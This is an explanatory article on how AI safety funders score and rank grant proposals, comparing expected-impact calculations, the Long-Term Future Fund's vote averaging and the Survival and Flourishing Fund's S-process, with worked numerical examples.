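# Scoring AI safety grant proposals by expected impact: how funders rank projects and how far the rankings can be trusted

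## What a funder tries to estimate when it scores a proposal

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, from both current systems and more capable ones that people might fail to control. AI companies pay for some of this research, and much of the rest depends on grants from foundations, wealthy donors and a few governments. Funders reject most of the proposals they receive from researchers and small organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, received more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. To compare that many proposals, funders often have people read each one and give it a numerical score.

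A score is any number that a funder or reviewer gives a proposal before the work begins. A reviewer can be an outside expert or a manager of the fund.

Suppose a researcher asks for $80,000 to spend six months on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes an answer. The researcher plans to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers that conflict with information the model holds. The funder wants to know whether the detector will work, how valuable it would be if it did, whether the work would happen without the grant, and what else the $80,000 could fund.

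Expected impact combines the first two answers. It is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Value needs a unit, and since none exists the funder can invent one and call it a point. Say there is a 10% chance that AI developers adopt the detector, worth 1,000 points, and a 30% chance of a partial result that other researchers build on, worth 100. There is a 55% chance of nothing useful. The remaining 5% is a bad outcome, worth −200, in which the findings mostly help developers make models more powerful. Then:

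0.10 × 1,000 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.55 × 0 + 0.05 × (−200) = 120 points

Most of the total comes from the unlikely big success. A reviewer who put the chance of that success at 5% instead of 10%, and moved the other 5% to "nothing useful", would get 70 points. Very few people can tell a 5% chance from a 10% one by reading a proposal.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If there is a 40% chance that another funder would pay for the same project, the grant adds only 60% of the 120 points, which is 72. (This leaves out one complication: the other funder would keep its $80,000 and could do some good with it elsewhere.)

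A funder can answer the last question, about other uses of the money, by setting a funding bar, the lowest score or estimated return at which it will pay. Suppose this funder has enough good proposals to require one point per $1,000. The detector offers 120 points for $80,000, or 1.5 per $1,000, which is above the bar. But the grant adds only 72 of those points, or 0.9 per $1,000, which is below it.

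Guessing what other funders will do is hard because those who haven't backed a project may have overlooked it or rejected it. The 80,000 Hours guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that good projects often go unnoticed, so a grantmaker's money changes more than people assume. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field.) The guide also warns of adverse selection, in which some proposals are still looking for money because other funders saw them and had good reasons to pass. Nobody else has backed the detector, so a funder should raise its estimate of what the grant adds and lower its estimate of what the project is worth.

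Reviewers estimate all of these numbers before the work begins. Predictive validity is how well scores given before funding match results measured afterwards. If a funder backs forty projects and asks independent experts to grade the results two years later, high predictive validity would mean that the projects with the best scores mostly got the best grades. However, a reviewer can estimate every probability carefully and still predict results no better than chance.

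### Three things a score can stand for

Funders use the word "score" for at least three quantities: the quality of the proposal, the probability that the project succeeds, and value for money. These are often correlated, so they are easy to confuse. A second researcher proposes a cheaper and less exciting project than the detector, asking for $10,000 to re-run a published safety test on newer models. No other funder is interested. The re-run has an 80% chance of giving a clear answer, which would be worth 30 points.

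| | Detector ($80,000) | Re-run test ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the proposal (reviewer's grade out of 10) | 9 | 6 |
| Probability of a useful result | 40% | 80% |
| Counterfactual impact (points) | 72 | 24 |
| Value for money (points per $1,000) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A panel grading quality would rank the detector first. A panel asked which project is more likely to succeed would choose the re-run, and so would a funder dividing impact by cost. But probability of success and value for money can produce different rankings. If the re-run cost $40,000, it would still be twice as likely to succeed as the detector, but it would return 0.6 points per $1,000 and rank below the detector on value for money.

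Large public funders mostly score something close to quality. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2023), the US government's medical research agency, set new rules for most research applications due from January 2025. Reviewers score the importance of the research from 1 to 9, and its rigour and feasibility on the same scale. They also give an overall impact score for the likelihood that the project will have "a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. Each reviewer judges how to combine the project's worth and its chance of success in that score. Reviewers comment on whether the budget is reasonable but must leave it out of the overall score, so two equally promising projects should score the same even if one costs ten times as much.

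The Alignment Project takes a little more account of cost. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and the resources it requests are likely to deliver. The budget has to be reasonable for the work, which guards against padding, but the detector could easily pass that test at $80,000 and still do less good per dollar than the re-run.

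### Why AI safety results are hard to value

The arithmetic above depends on the 1,000 points, which nobody knows how to measure. A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases before and after, but an AI safety funder usually wants to lower the chance of a disaster that has not happened, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a project has lowered it.

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI models, are an obvious but flawed substitute. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass/fail rate, which gives a trivial failure the same weight as a grave one. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity. The researchers also point out that halving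 a test score need not halve the harm. In one illustration, a model refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After they allowed for how often real users make such requests, the estimated rate of exposure was about seven times higher in the hate category.

A funder also has to judge whether a higher score on a safety benchmark reflects a safer model or only a more capable one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) computed a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from their results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with it. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so this supposed measure of alignment was hard to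 distinguish from a measure of capability. Not every safety benchmark correlated this strongly with capability, and the models are now old. But a grantee who reports a higher safety score may have built, or simply used, a more capable model, so the funder needs to see the model's capability score as well.

Papers and citations are easier to count but are weaker evidence of impact. A citation is evidence that another researcher found the work worth mentioning, but not that a developer changed how it trains or tests a model, which is the outcome the funder wants. The detector could be cited a hundred times without ever being run on a system that anyone uses, while a private memo that persuades one company to add a test would get no citations.

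The impact of grants meant to enlarge the field is even harder to estimate, because their results are other people's careers and projects. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed one of its early AI safety grants, a contribution to a wider call for proposals, and found its success "somewhat difficult to assess". It asked, among other things, which of the resulting projects its own money had been responsible for. This is the same counterfactual question a funder faces when scoring a proposal, though it should be easier to answer after the fact.

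A funder also tries to estimate whether a grant could do harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes how well-meant safety work can bring dangers closer, and calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". For example, some ways of making models more truthful simply make them more accurate, and so more capable. The paper recommends that researchers report gains in safety and capability together. Grants can backfire in other ways too. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that set off a political backlash, and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

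In the detector's case, raising the chance of the bad outcome from 5% to 20%, and lowering the chance of "nothing useful" by the same amount, cuts expected impact from 120 points to 90. Reviewers therefore need a scale that lets them mark a project as worse than nothing. They can do this with the Long-Term Future Fund's votes, which run from −5 to +5, but not with a scale from 1 to 9.

A project's value also depends on timing. A detector that arrives while developers are still choosing their safety methods is worth more than the same detector two years later, when the models may work differently. If a slow decision reduces the value of the big success by a fifth, the 1,000 points become 800 and expected impact drops from 120 to 100. Delay can also prevent a project from starting. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who left a major AI laboratory and founded a new organisation with seed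 money from Coefficient Giving. Both had other offers, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

The size of this discount should depend on when the funder expects AI to transform the world, and people disagree about that. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* treats transformation within the next few years as a serious possibility, and argues that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, partly because organisations need time to hire and plan. A funder who expects transformation later could reasonably rank a five-year programme of theory above the six-month detector.

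### How much money there is, and who gives it

Spending on AI safety was small for most of the field's history. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated it at $1.75 million in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016, and roughly forecast $10.5 million for 2017. 80,000 Hours puts 2017 donations at around $9 million, which is roughly consistent with that forecast because the AI Impacts figures also include companies' own spending.

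Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. The funder's own published figure is $351 million, which covers only technical safety, security and building up the field. It expects to pass $1 billion for that work in 2026, and in August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

More funding may come from the co-founders and employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. No one knows how much of it will reach AI safety, and many employees who might also give cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

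The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for applicants and donors, gives rough sizes for the main funders. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the digest counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

- Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, expects to give about $1 billion in 2026 and relies largely on its staff's judgement.
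- Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and may direct $350 million.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million.
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give $100 million.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes $20–40 million, mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and has reviewers value each extra dollar.
- Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, expects to give $20 million by the same method.
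- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gives perhaps $20 million, mainly to academics.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools several donors' money, around $10 million a year, for urgent gaps.
- Manifund, a public platform on which individual grantmakers decide independently, moves about $6 million.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, plans about $4 million in quick grants to individuals and new projects.
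- The Long-Term Future Fund gives around $3 million a year in small grants and averages its reviewers' votes.

AISI's Alignment Project, which the bulletin leaves out, has £27 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities.

Money is no longer the main constraint for Coefficient Giving, at the top of this list, which says it is held back mostly by staff time. According to the bulletin, it has 70 people working on AI safety, or roughly $14 million in grants per person in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A funder in that position also has to consider whether the twenty hours needed to judge the $80,000 detector properly would do more good on a $10 million proposal.

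## The Long-Term Future Fund: averaging votes from −5 to +5

The $80,000 detector is the sort of small project that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in. The fund opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. It paid for early-stage work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. In the year to March 2023, it made 263 grants averaging $34,600. Its managers chose which projects to fund by voting.

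The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes the procedure. One manager, the principal investigator, weighed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average exceeded its bar, which was 2.9 in August 2023 and had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 before that.

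The fund rejected some applications at a first look, without a vote. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 50.0% excluding these desk rejections and 37.4% including them, which implies that the fund desk-rejected about a quarter of all applications.

The number of voters varied, but Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, said two or three evaluators were typical. Daniel Eth, another manager, added in the same session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023) that more people looked at grants near the funding bar and at those where a mistake would matter more. A colleague said that one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then checked the decision, which fits Zhang's figure if the chair counts as an evaluator. The fund had little time for more evaluation because it was making about 250 grants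 a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. For most applications, the average was close to one person's opinion, and the voting rule mattered mainly near the bar.

The 2.9 bar dates from 2023. When the Long-Term Future Fund described a new set of borderline grants in November 2024, it gave no figure for the bar. Its managers stepped down in 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), about three quarters of the remaining money will be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, which does not average votes. The rest will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and launched without a published scoring rule. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some LTFF managers plan to keep making grants part-time, still averages votes. Its undated page *Our grantmaking process* describes the same steps as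 the LTFF's and a bar "likely" between 2.5 and 3.

The closing announcement says the new team did not keep the old name because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which assesses grantmakers on behalf of donors, similarly decided that its evaluation of the LTFF could not carry over to the successor (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). The same caution applies to the scores, because their meaning depended on the managers who gave them, and those managers did not all mean the same thing by a 3.

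### What the points mean

In principle, a score of zero meant making the grant was equivalent to burning the money. A negative score meant the project would do harm even if it cost nothing.

One manager explained this to a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 post, but described voting differently in practice. If a grant looked slightly harmful but the manager was neither confident nor very worried, the manager usually scored it well below the bar and still above zero. That made it easier for colleagues who were surer of the project to outvote the manager. The manager would give zero to a project they were confident was worthless, so a project they thought mildly harmful could score higher than one they thought useless.

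A second manager did use negative scores in such cases. When unsure, this manager added a note offering to change or delete the vote if others felt strongly.

So two people with the same doubt about the same project could vote +1 and −1. With four voters, a two-point difference in one vote changes the average by half a point, as much as the fund raised its bar when it went from 2.0 to 2.5.

### How much one opponent can do

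Suppose four managers vote and a project needs an average score of at least 2.9 to pass. If three of them give a project 4 and the fourth gives it −1, the average is 2.75 and the project fails. Another project gets 3 from everyone and passes, although three of the four managers gave the first a higher score.

If the fourth manager had raised the −1 to +1, the first project would have averaged 3.25 and passed. It would also have passed, with an average of exactly 3.0, if that manager had voted 0, the score for a complete waste of money. A manager voting honestly could therefore have blocked this project only by thinking it at least slightly worse than a waste of money.

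The opponent's power to block the project depends on how many others vote and how highly they score it. This table gives the score the last voter must exceed for the project to pass a bar of 2.9.

| Other managers voting | They all give 3 | They all give 4 | They all give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | any vote passes |

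If an evaluator softens their vote to +1 and only one colleague votes +4, the project still goes unfunded. Softening a vote lets colleagues prevail only when there are enough of them, and the LTFF typically had two or three evaluators in total.

Whether a manager with doubts should soften a vote depends on the reason for the doubts. Zhang says that research which excited one or a few managers sometimes looked useless to others. Suppose three managers vote 4. If the fourth is merely unconvinced and knows the subject less well than they do, a −1 would make the fund reject a good project, so +1 is the better vote. But the fourth manager may know something that would change the others' minds, such as that the applicant has a history of deceiving colleagues. A +1 would then let through a grant that all four would have rejected if they had known. The fourth manager could prevent this by voting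 negative and explaining why in a note. In September 2023, however, a manager admitted that the number of applications had left little time to discuss grants.

The size of the possible harm matters too, and the voting scale records it badly. Suppose three managers each think a project is worth 100 points, in the invented unit used for the detector, and a fourth expects it to do 20 points of damage. The mean of their estimates is 70, so the project still looks good. If the fourth expects 500 points of damage, the mean is −50 and the fund should refuse. But no manager can vote below −5, and four votes of 5 would outvote a single −5, with an average of 3.0. Separately from the votes, the fund said it would refuse any project it believed harmful in expectation, however much money it had. The ARM Fund also tries to screen out grants with a high chance of serious harm, such as work that might greatly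 speed up AI progress.

The limit at +5 causes the opposite problem. Zhang describes cases in which one manager championed a project as potentially world-saving and the others disagreed. If the champion thinks it is worth 1,000 points and three colleagues think it is worth nothing, the mean estimate is 250, about twice the detector's 120. But their votes would be 5, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.25, far below the bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method gives a lone enthusiast much more influence. The LTFF briefly tried weighted votes but dropped them, and the manager who mentioned this could not remember why.

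An applicant's score also depended on who voted. Eth said in the Long-Term Future Fund session that he tended to vote lower than his colleagues on biosecurity, because he thought the fund had supported too much of it at the expense of AI. Whether a biosecurity project near the bar was funded could therefore depend on whether Eth had time to vote on it.

### How the bar moved with the money

The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. Donations had fallen, while applications had increased and, in the managers' view, improved. The project with votes of 4, 4, 4 and −1 would have cleared either earlier bar.

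Caleb Parikh ran EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation. To show donors what their money would buy, he ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each band of the ranking and combined them into fictional ones. Each row of the table gives an example from the LTFF's list that the fund would probably reject if it had only the sum in the row above.

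| Money for six months | Bar | Fictional project that becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
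| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to change field, after an earlier grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Conference travel to present an alignment paper that the managers do not find very impactful ($2,000) |

The subject hardly changes from row to row. The decline is mostly in the applicant's record or the managers' enthusiasm for the particular plan. Zhang describes a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research. A well-known researcher might be keen on the project while the fund's managers are not. The median application of this kind would have scored between 2.0 and 2.5, so the same application could have won a grant in October 2022 and been turned down the following spring.

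The nine fictionalised grants from November 2024 were all at or just below the funding bar at the time. The smallest, at $6,000, paid for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing small parts of a language model with readable computer programs. The largest, at $175,000, paid for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. Others included $65,000 to test whether language models pursue goals, $50,000 for a year of building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia, and $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on AI governance. Several of the applicants had published in good journals or advised governments.

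The Long-Term Future Fund did not say which of the nine it had funded, and a reader complained. Knowing the decisions might not have taught applicants much, though. The fund told donors that extra money would fund projects of similar or slightly lower quality, so there was no large gap in quality between projects just above the funding cutoff and those just below it. One manager's choice between +1 and −1 could easily decide whether a project near the cutoff was funded.

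### Whether a vote takes account of cost

The principal investigator considered cost when assessing a grant, and the fund said its managers asked whether the grant was a good enough use of limited money. A vote near the funding threshold was therefore a rough judgement of value for money.

Elsewhere on the scale it was less than that. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that managers generally scored an application to work out how likely it was to reach the bar, "not to track explicit expected cost-effectiveness". They scored clear acceptances and clear rejections less precisely. The zero point ignores cost altogether, so a $2,000 grant that achieves nothing and a $169,000 grant that achieves nothing both deserve a zero. (Those sums are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the fund's grant sizes, as one reader calculated them.)

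This is tolerable while the funding bar stays the same, because the fund needs only a yes or a no. It becomes a problem when money runs short and the bar has to rise a long way. The fund then has to choose among projects it had previously approved, using scores that nobody gave much thought to. The first row of the table above, where the fund has only $100,000 to spend, depends on those scores.

The scale also doesn't specify whether managers should vote on the total good a grant would do or on the good per dollar. These two measures rank the detector and the cheap re-run in opposite orders. A back-of-the-envelope calculation, a short estimate of a grant's return from a few rough numbers, would show which measure a manager had in mind. But Parikh said in 2023 that the fund had no shared tool for these calculations, and managers used whatever they liked. Zhang wrote that funders in this community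 ought to have detailed estimates of what their grants are worth and careful reviews afterwards, but that "we aren't very competent."

Managers argued about cost when an applicant asked for unusually high pay. The normal policy was to offer 70% of what the person could earn elsewhere. For a PhD student with skills that technology companies want, that came to far more than a university would pay. Some managers cared most about the expected value of the grant, and others about fairness between grantees or the norms of academia. A manager who liked the research could therefore give it a low vote because of the salary.

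### Paying for projects that will probably fail

The fund practised hits-based giving. It expected many of its grants to achieve little, but accepted a high chance of failure on each project because a few successes might be valuable enough to make up for the rest. The ARM Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, and gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but that could change national policy if they don't. EA Funds makes the same argument for the LTFF's successor, and warns donors that most of its grants will have little or no impact.

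Adam Gleave, then one of the managers, gave a further reason in the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) question session. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people is bad for morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time, so some people who might be excellent never get a job. A grant for a few months of independent work lets them build a portfolio that employers can judge. Even if the research leads nowhere, others in the field learn something about the researcher.

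A funder can also learn about a type of project from a grant, and can estimate the value of that information. For example, a $40,000 pilot might do no good in itself but have a 20% chance of revealing an approach that would produce 300 points for a further $100,000. At the funding bar used for the detector, one point per $1,000, that $100,000 would otherwise produce 100 points, so finding the approach is worth an extra 200. A 20% chance of 200 extra points is worth 40 points, which is what the pilot's $40,000 would have produced elsewhere, so the pilot meets the bar on the value of its information alone.

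The calculation assumes that the funder stops when the pilot fails. If it paid the second $100,000 regardless, it would get an average of 60 points for the money, well below the bar. Gleave said the LTFF set a higher bar for renewals because it was willing to back projects that might well not work, but did not want to renew those that clearly weren't working.

The managers' favourite example is Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The fund first paid him in April 2019, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts. According to the ARM Fund, the grant was partly a test of whether videos could work. The managers had renewed it by late 2020 and now count it among their better grants.

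This philosophy conflicts with the voting rule. Informed people tend to disagree about projects with a small chance of a very large success, and averaging capped votes favours projects that everyone moderately likes. The conflict probably affected few of the LTFF's grants, since one manager and the chair settled most of them. It would have mattered most for proposals near the funding threshold, where more managers voted.

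## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: valuing each extra dollar

The LTFF averaged its managers' votes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead lets each reviewer, whom it calls a recommender, direct a separate share of the money. Recommenders estimate how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant, and software allocates their shares accordingly. The fund calls this the S-process, with the S standing for simulation, because recommenders can watch the allocation change as they revise their estimates. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and two colleagues developed it, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

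SFF recommends grants and leaves the decision to its funders. In the main rounds of 2024 and 2025 the only funder was Tallinn.

### From curves to grants

Marginal value is the good a project would do with its next dollar. It usually falls as the project receives more money. A project's first $50,000 might pay its only researcher, while its last $50,000 might pay an assistant who saves that researcher a few hours a week. A recommender draws a curve showing this decline for each applicant.

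In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) recalls that recommenders used to set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and how the curve bends in between. By 2024 they could build the curve from straight segments, which let them value a project's first $100,000 highly and anything beyond that at almost nothing.

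A round has six steps:

1. Organisations apply. Any that wins an early "speculation grant" is sure of a place in the round.
2. Between four and twelve recommenders skim these applications, investigate some of them and draw their curves.
3. The recommenders meet several times to discuss their evaluations, then revise the curves. They have used approval voting to choose what to discuss, with each person backing as many topics as they like.
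4. Tallinn draws curves for the recommenders themselves, showing how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. These determine the recommenders' budgets.
5. Software allocates the money.
6. Tallinn makes any final changes.

In the fifth step, the software takes the recommenders "in succession", as the Survival and Flourishing Fund puts it. On each turn, it gives money from one recommender's budget to the application that recommender values most, given what the application has already received from everyone. Mowshowitz gives the size of each turn as $1,000. The turns continue until all the budgets are spent.

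Tallinn doesn't have to accept the result. He can change the amounts, decline to make a grant, or fund something the process did not endorse.

### Splitting $100,000 between two projects

For example, suppose one recommender has $100,000 and two applicants. The recommender thinks the first $1,000 given to project A would do 10 points of good, and that the value of each further $1,000 would fall in a straight line to zero at $200,000. Project B starts at 6 points and also reaches zero at $200,000.

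The first $80,000 all goes to A, because A's next dollar is worth more than B's until A has received that much. By then A's value has dropped to 6, and the two projects share the rest. B gets five dollars for every three that go to A, because B's value falls more slowly. If x is the amount A receives, in thousands of dollars, the money runs out when:

10 − 0.05x = 6 − 0.03(100 − x), so x = 87.5

A receives $87,500 and B receives $12,500, and another $1,000 would do 5.625 points of good at either. (Software allocating money in $1,000 steps would stop at $88,000 and $12,000.) If the two values differed, the recommender could do more good by moving money from the one with the lower value to the one with the higher.

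A funder who ranked A above B and funded A first would give A the whole $100,000. The last $1,000 would add about 5 points, when it could have added 6 as B's first $1,000. The table compares the total good done by each method, including when the budget is large enough to fund A in full.

| Budget | Fund A first | Equalise marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 750 points | 756 points (A $87,500, B $12,500) |
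| $200,000 | 1,000 points | 1,225 points (A $125,000, B $75,000) |

With $100,000, the gain is less than 1%, which hardly justifies drawing the curves. With $200,000, it is 22.5%, because under the ranking A's last $75,000 goes to work that the recommender considers nearly worthless. Curves are most useful when a funder has enough money to give its favourites more than they can use well.

The curves also remove an ambiguity in the LTFF's votes, which could stand for either total good or good per dollar. The height of a curve is the good done per dollar, and the area under it is the total good.

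### Several recommenders at once

A second recommender, also with $100,000, now joins. This recommender thinks A is worthless and values B at 8 points for the first $1,000, falling to zero at $200,000, and so gives everything to B. The first recommender, who would have given B $12,500 if acting alone, now gives the full $100,000 to A because the second is funding B.

So the amount a recommender gives a project can be a poor guide to what they think of it. Recommenders may also be tempted to mark down a project that others are likely to fund and keep their own budget for something else. Mowshowitz sharply lowered his values for groups that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. If he was right about the others, that is a reasonable estimate of counterfactual impact. But if all the recommenders reason this way about the same project, it could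 get nothing even though they all like it. Mowshowitz later wrote, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, that SFF is unusually good at getting everyone to cooperate on not gaming the system.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the S-process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone likes, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). A single recommender can give a project money without persuading anyone else, whereas at the LTFF colleagues could easily outvote a project's only supporter.

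The fund's reason is hits-based giving. A recommender from the 2026 round adds in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the best projects from several points of view each get funded, and that the funder never has to give any one person much power. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which a donor picks a foundation and defers to it on the details.

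The drawback is that recommenders who oppose a project cannot vote against it. They can argue in the meetings, try to convince Tallinn, or publicly disown the recommendation afterwards. At least two recommenders disowned the 2025 recommendation of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, and it stayed on the list. This is how hits-based giving should work if they were worried about wasted money, but if they thought the project could do serious harm, it is a weakness that Tallinn has to correct himself. The rule also gives the most optimistic recommender the most influence over any one project, even when the optimism is mistaken.

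The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges that an applicant's result depends heavily on who is reviewing that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got a recommendation of $54,000 in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025. The round's total grew by about 80%, which can explain only a little of the increase. The 2024 figure was low even though Mowshowitz, one of that year's recommenders, thought MIRI deserved support. It needed more than his whole budget, and he expected other donors to understand its case easily.

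Since 2024 the fund has partly offset the rule with a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone's. It directed $1.69 million in 2024, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total each time. It made a large difference to a few organisations, including FAR AI, a research group that got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way.

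### How recommenders spend their time

Drawing a good curve takes more knowledge than casting a vote, and recommenders have little time to acquire it. In 2024 Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to evaluate, and around $1 million depended on his decisions. He compared the work to "blitz chess". He read most applications once, looked at some of the linked documents, and moved on if the project seemed unlikely to meet his bar. He had a call of 30 to 60 minutes with most of the organisations he looked into further.

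He was most confident when he had one signal that was hard to fake, such as a major accomplishment he could check or a recommendation from someone he trusted. He admits this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it but doubts he did enough.

The organisers say the 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from 120 in 2025. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, they told recommenders that they would only have to spend 30 hours, but the required work took much longer. One early task was to spend an hour rating 150 to 200 applications from 0 to 4 for interest, which allows about 20 seconds each. The post's author thinks they read no application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. The organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals. Even so, 30 hours allows only 36 minutes for each of those, with no time left for meetings.

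A recommender can also understand a project and still draw the wrong curve. One experienced recommender's curves all fell to zero by $1.7 million, as if no organisation could use more than that. After the post's author objected, the recommender extended some of them. A recommender who suspected they were the one described said the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the post as a whole. The software calculates grants from the values recommenders enter for different amounts of money, so such a mistake can change who gets funded without anyone intending it.

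Despite these complaints, the author thinks the grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. This is one participant's guess, made before Tallinn decided what to fund in that round.

Applicants have also learned what the process rewards. After reviewing for the fund in 2021, Mowshowitz wrote publicly that it rewarded organisations for asking for a lot of money and telling a tidy story backed by credible names. In 2024 he saw many applications that did both.

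The old three-number curves rewarded large requests. Suppose a recommender values a project's first $1,000 at 10 points and stops giving when the value of another $1,000 drops to 5. If the project can use only $100,000, the value falls in a straight line to zero at that amount and reaches 5 at $50,000. If the applicant persuades the recommender that the project could use $500,000, the value reaches 5 at $250,000, so the project gets five times as much. The newer curves let a recommender value the first $100,000 highly and then cut the value sharply. Mowshowitz also went back through his evaluations to reward modest requests. He guesses that asking for somewhat more still helps on average, though less than before.

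### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for some projects, so the fund also offers faster speculation grants. As of February 2025, about 40 people called speculators could make these grants from a combined budget of roughly $20 million, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. The grants also filter applications for the main rounds. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, and Mowshowitz credits the requirement to get one with greatly raising the quality of the applications he read.

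If the recommenders later settle on more than the speculation grant, the organisation also receives the difference. If they settle on less, it keeps the full speculation grant. In 2025, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 from speculators, while the recommenders would have given it $85,000. The year before, the figures were $260,000 and $53,000.

The fund adjusts each speculator's budget according to how highly the recommenders value that speculator's grants. In the fund's example, a speculator named Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it. According to the recommenders' curves, this $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to pay speculators three times this equivalent amount, so Alice gets $99,000 on top of her remaining $150,000, and her budget becomes $249,000.

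This rewards Alice for predicting what the recommenders will like. Her budget would grow by the same amount even if the project later failed, and SFF generally does not track what grantees do after a grant. The fund therefore checks one group's judgement against another's, but does not routinely check either against results.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund began offering some of its money as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as an organisation raises donations elsewhere. The applicant chooses the rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. FAR AI chose the lowest rate for a pledge of $719,000, so it would have to raise nearly $2.9 million to receive the full amount.

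Asking for a match improves an applicant's chances, because the software counts the outside donations as part of what the pledge achieves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes the calculation. The software first calculates what each organisation would receive without matching and the value of that money. It then recalculates the value with the outside money the pledge is expected to attract, and divides the new value by the old one. It multiplies the organisation's curves by the result and allocates the money again.

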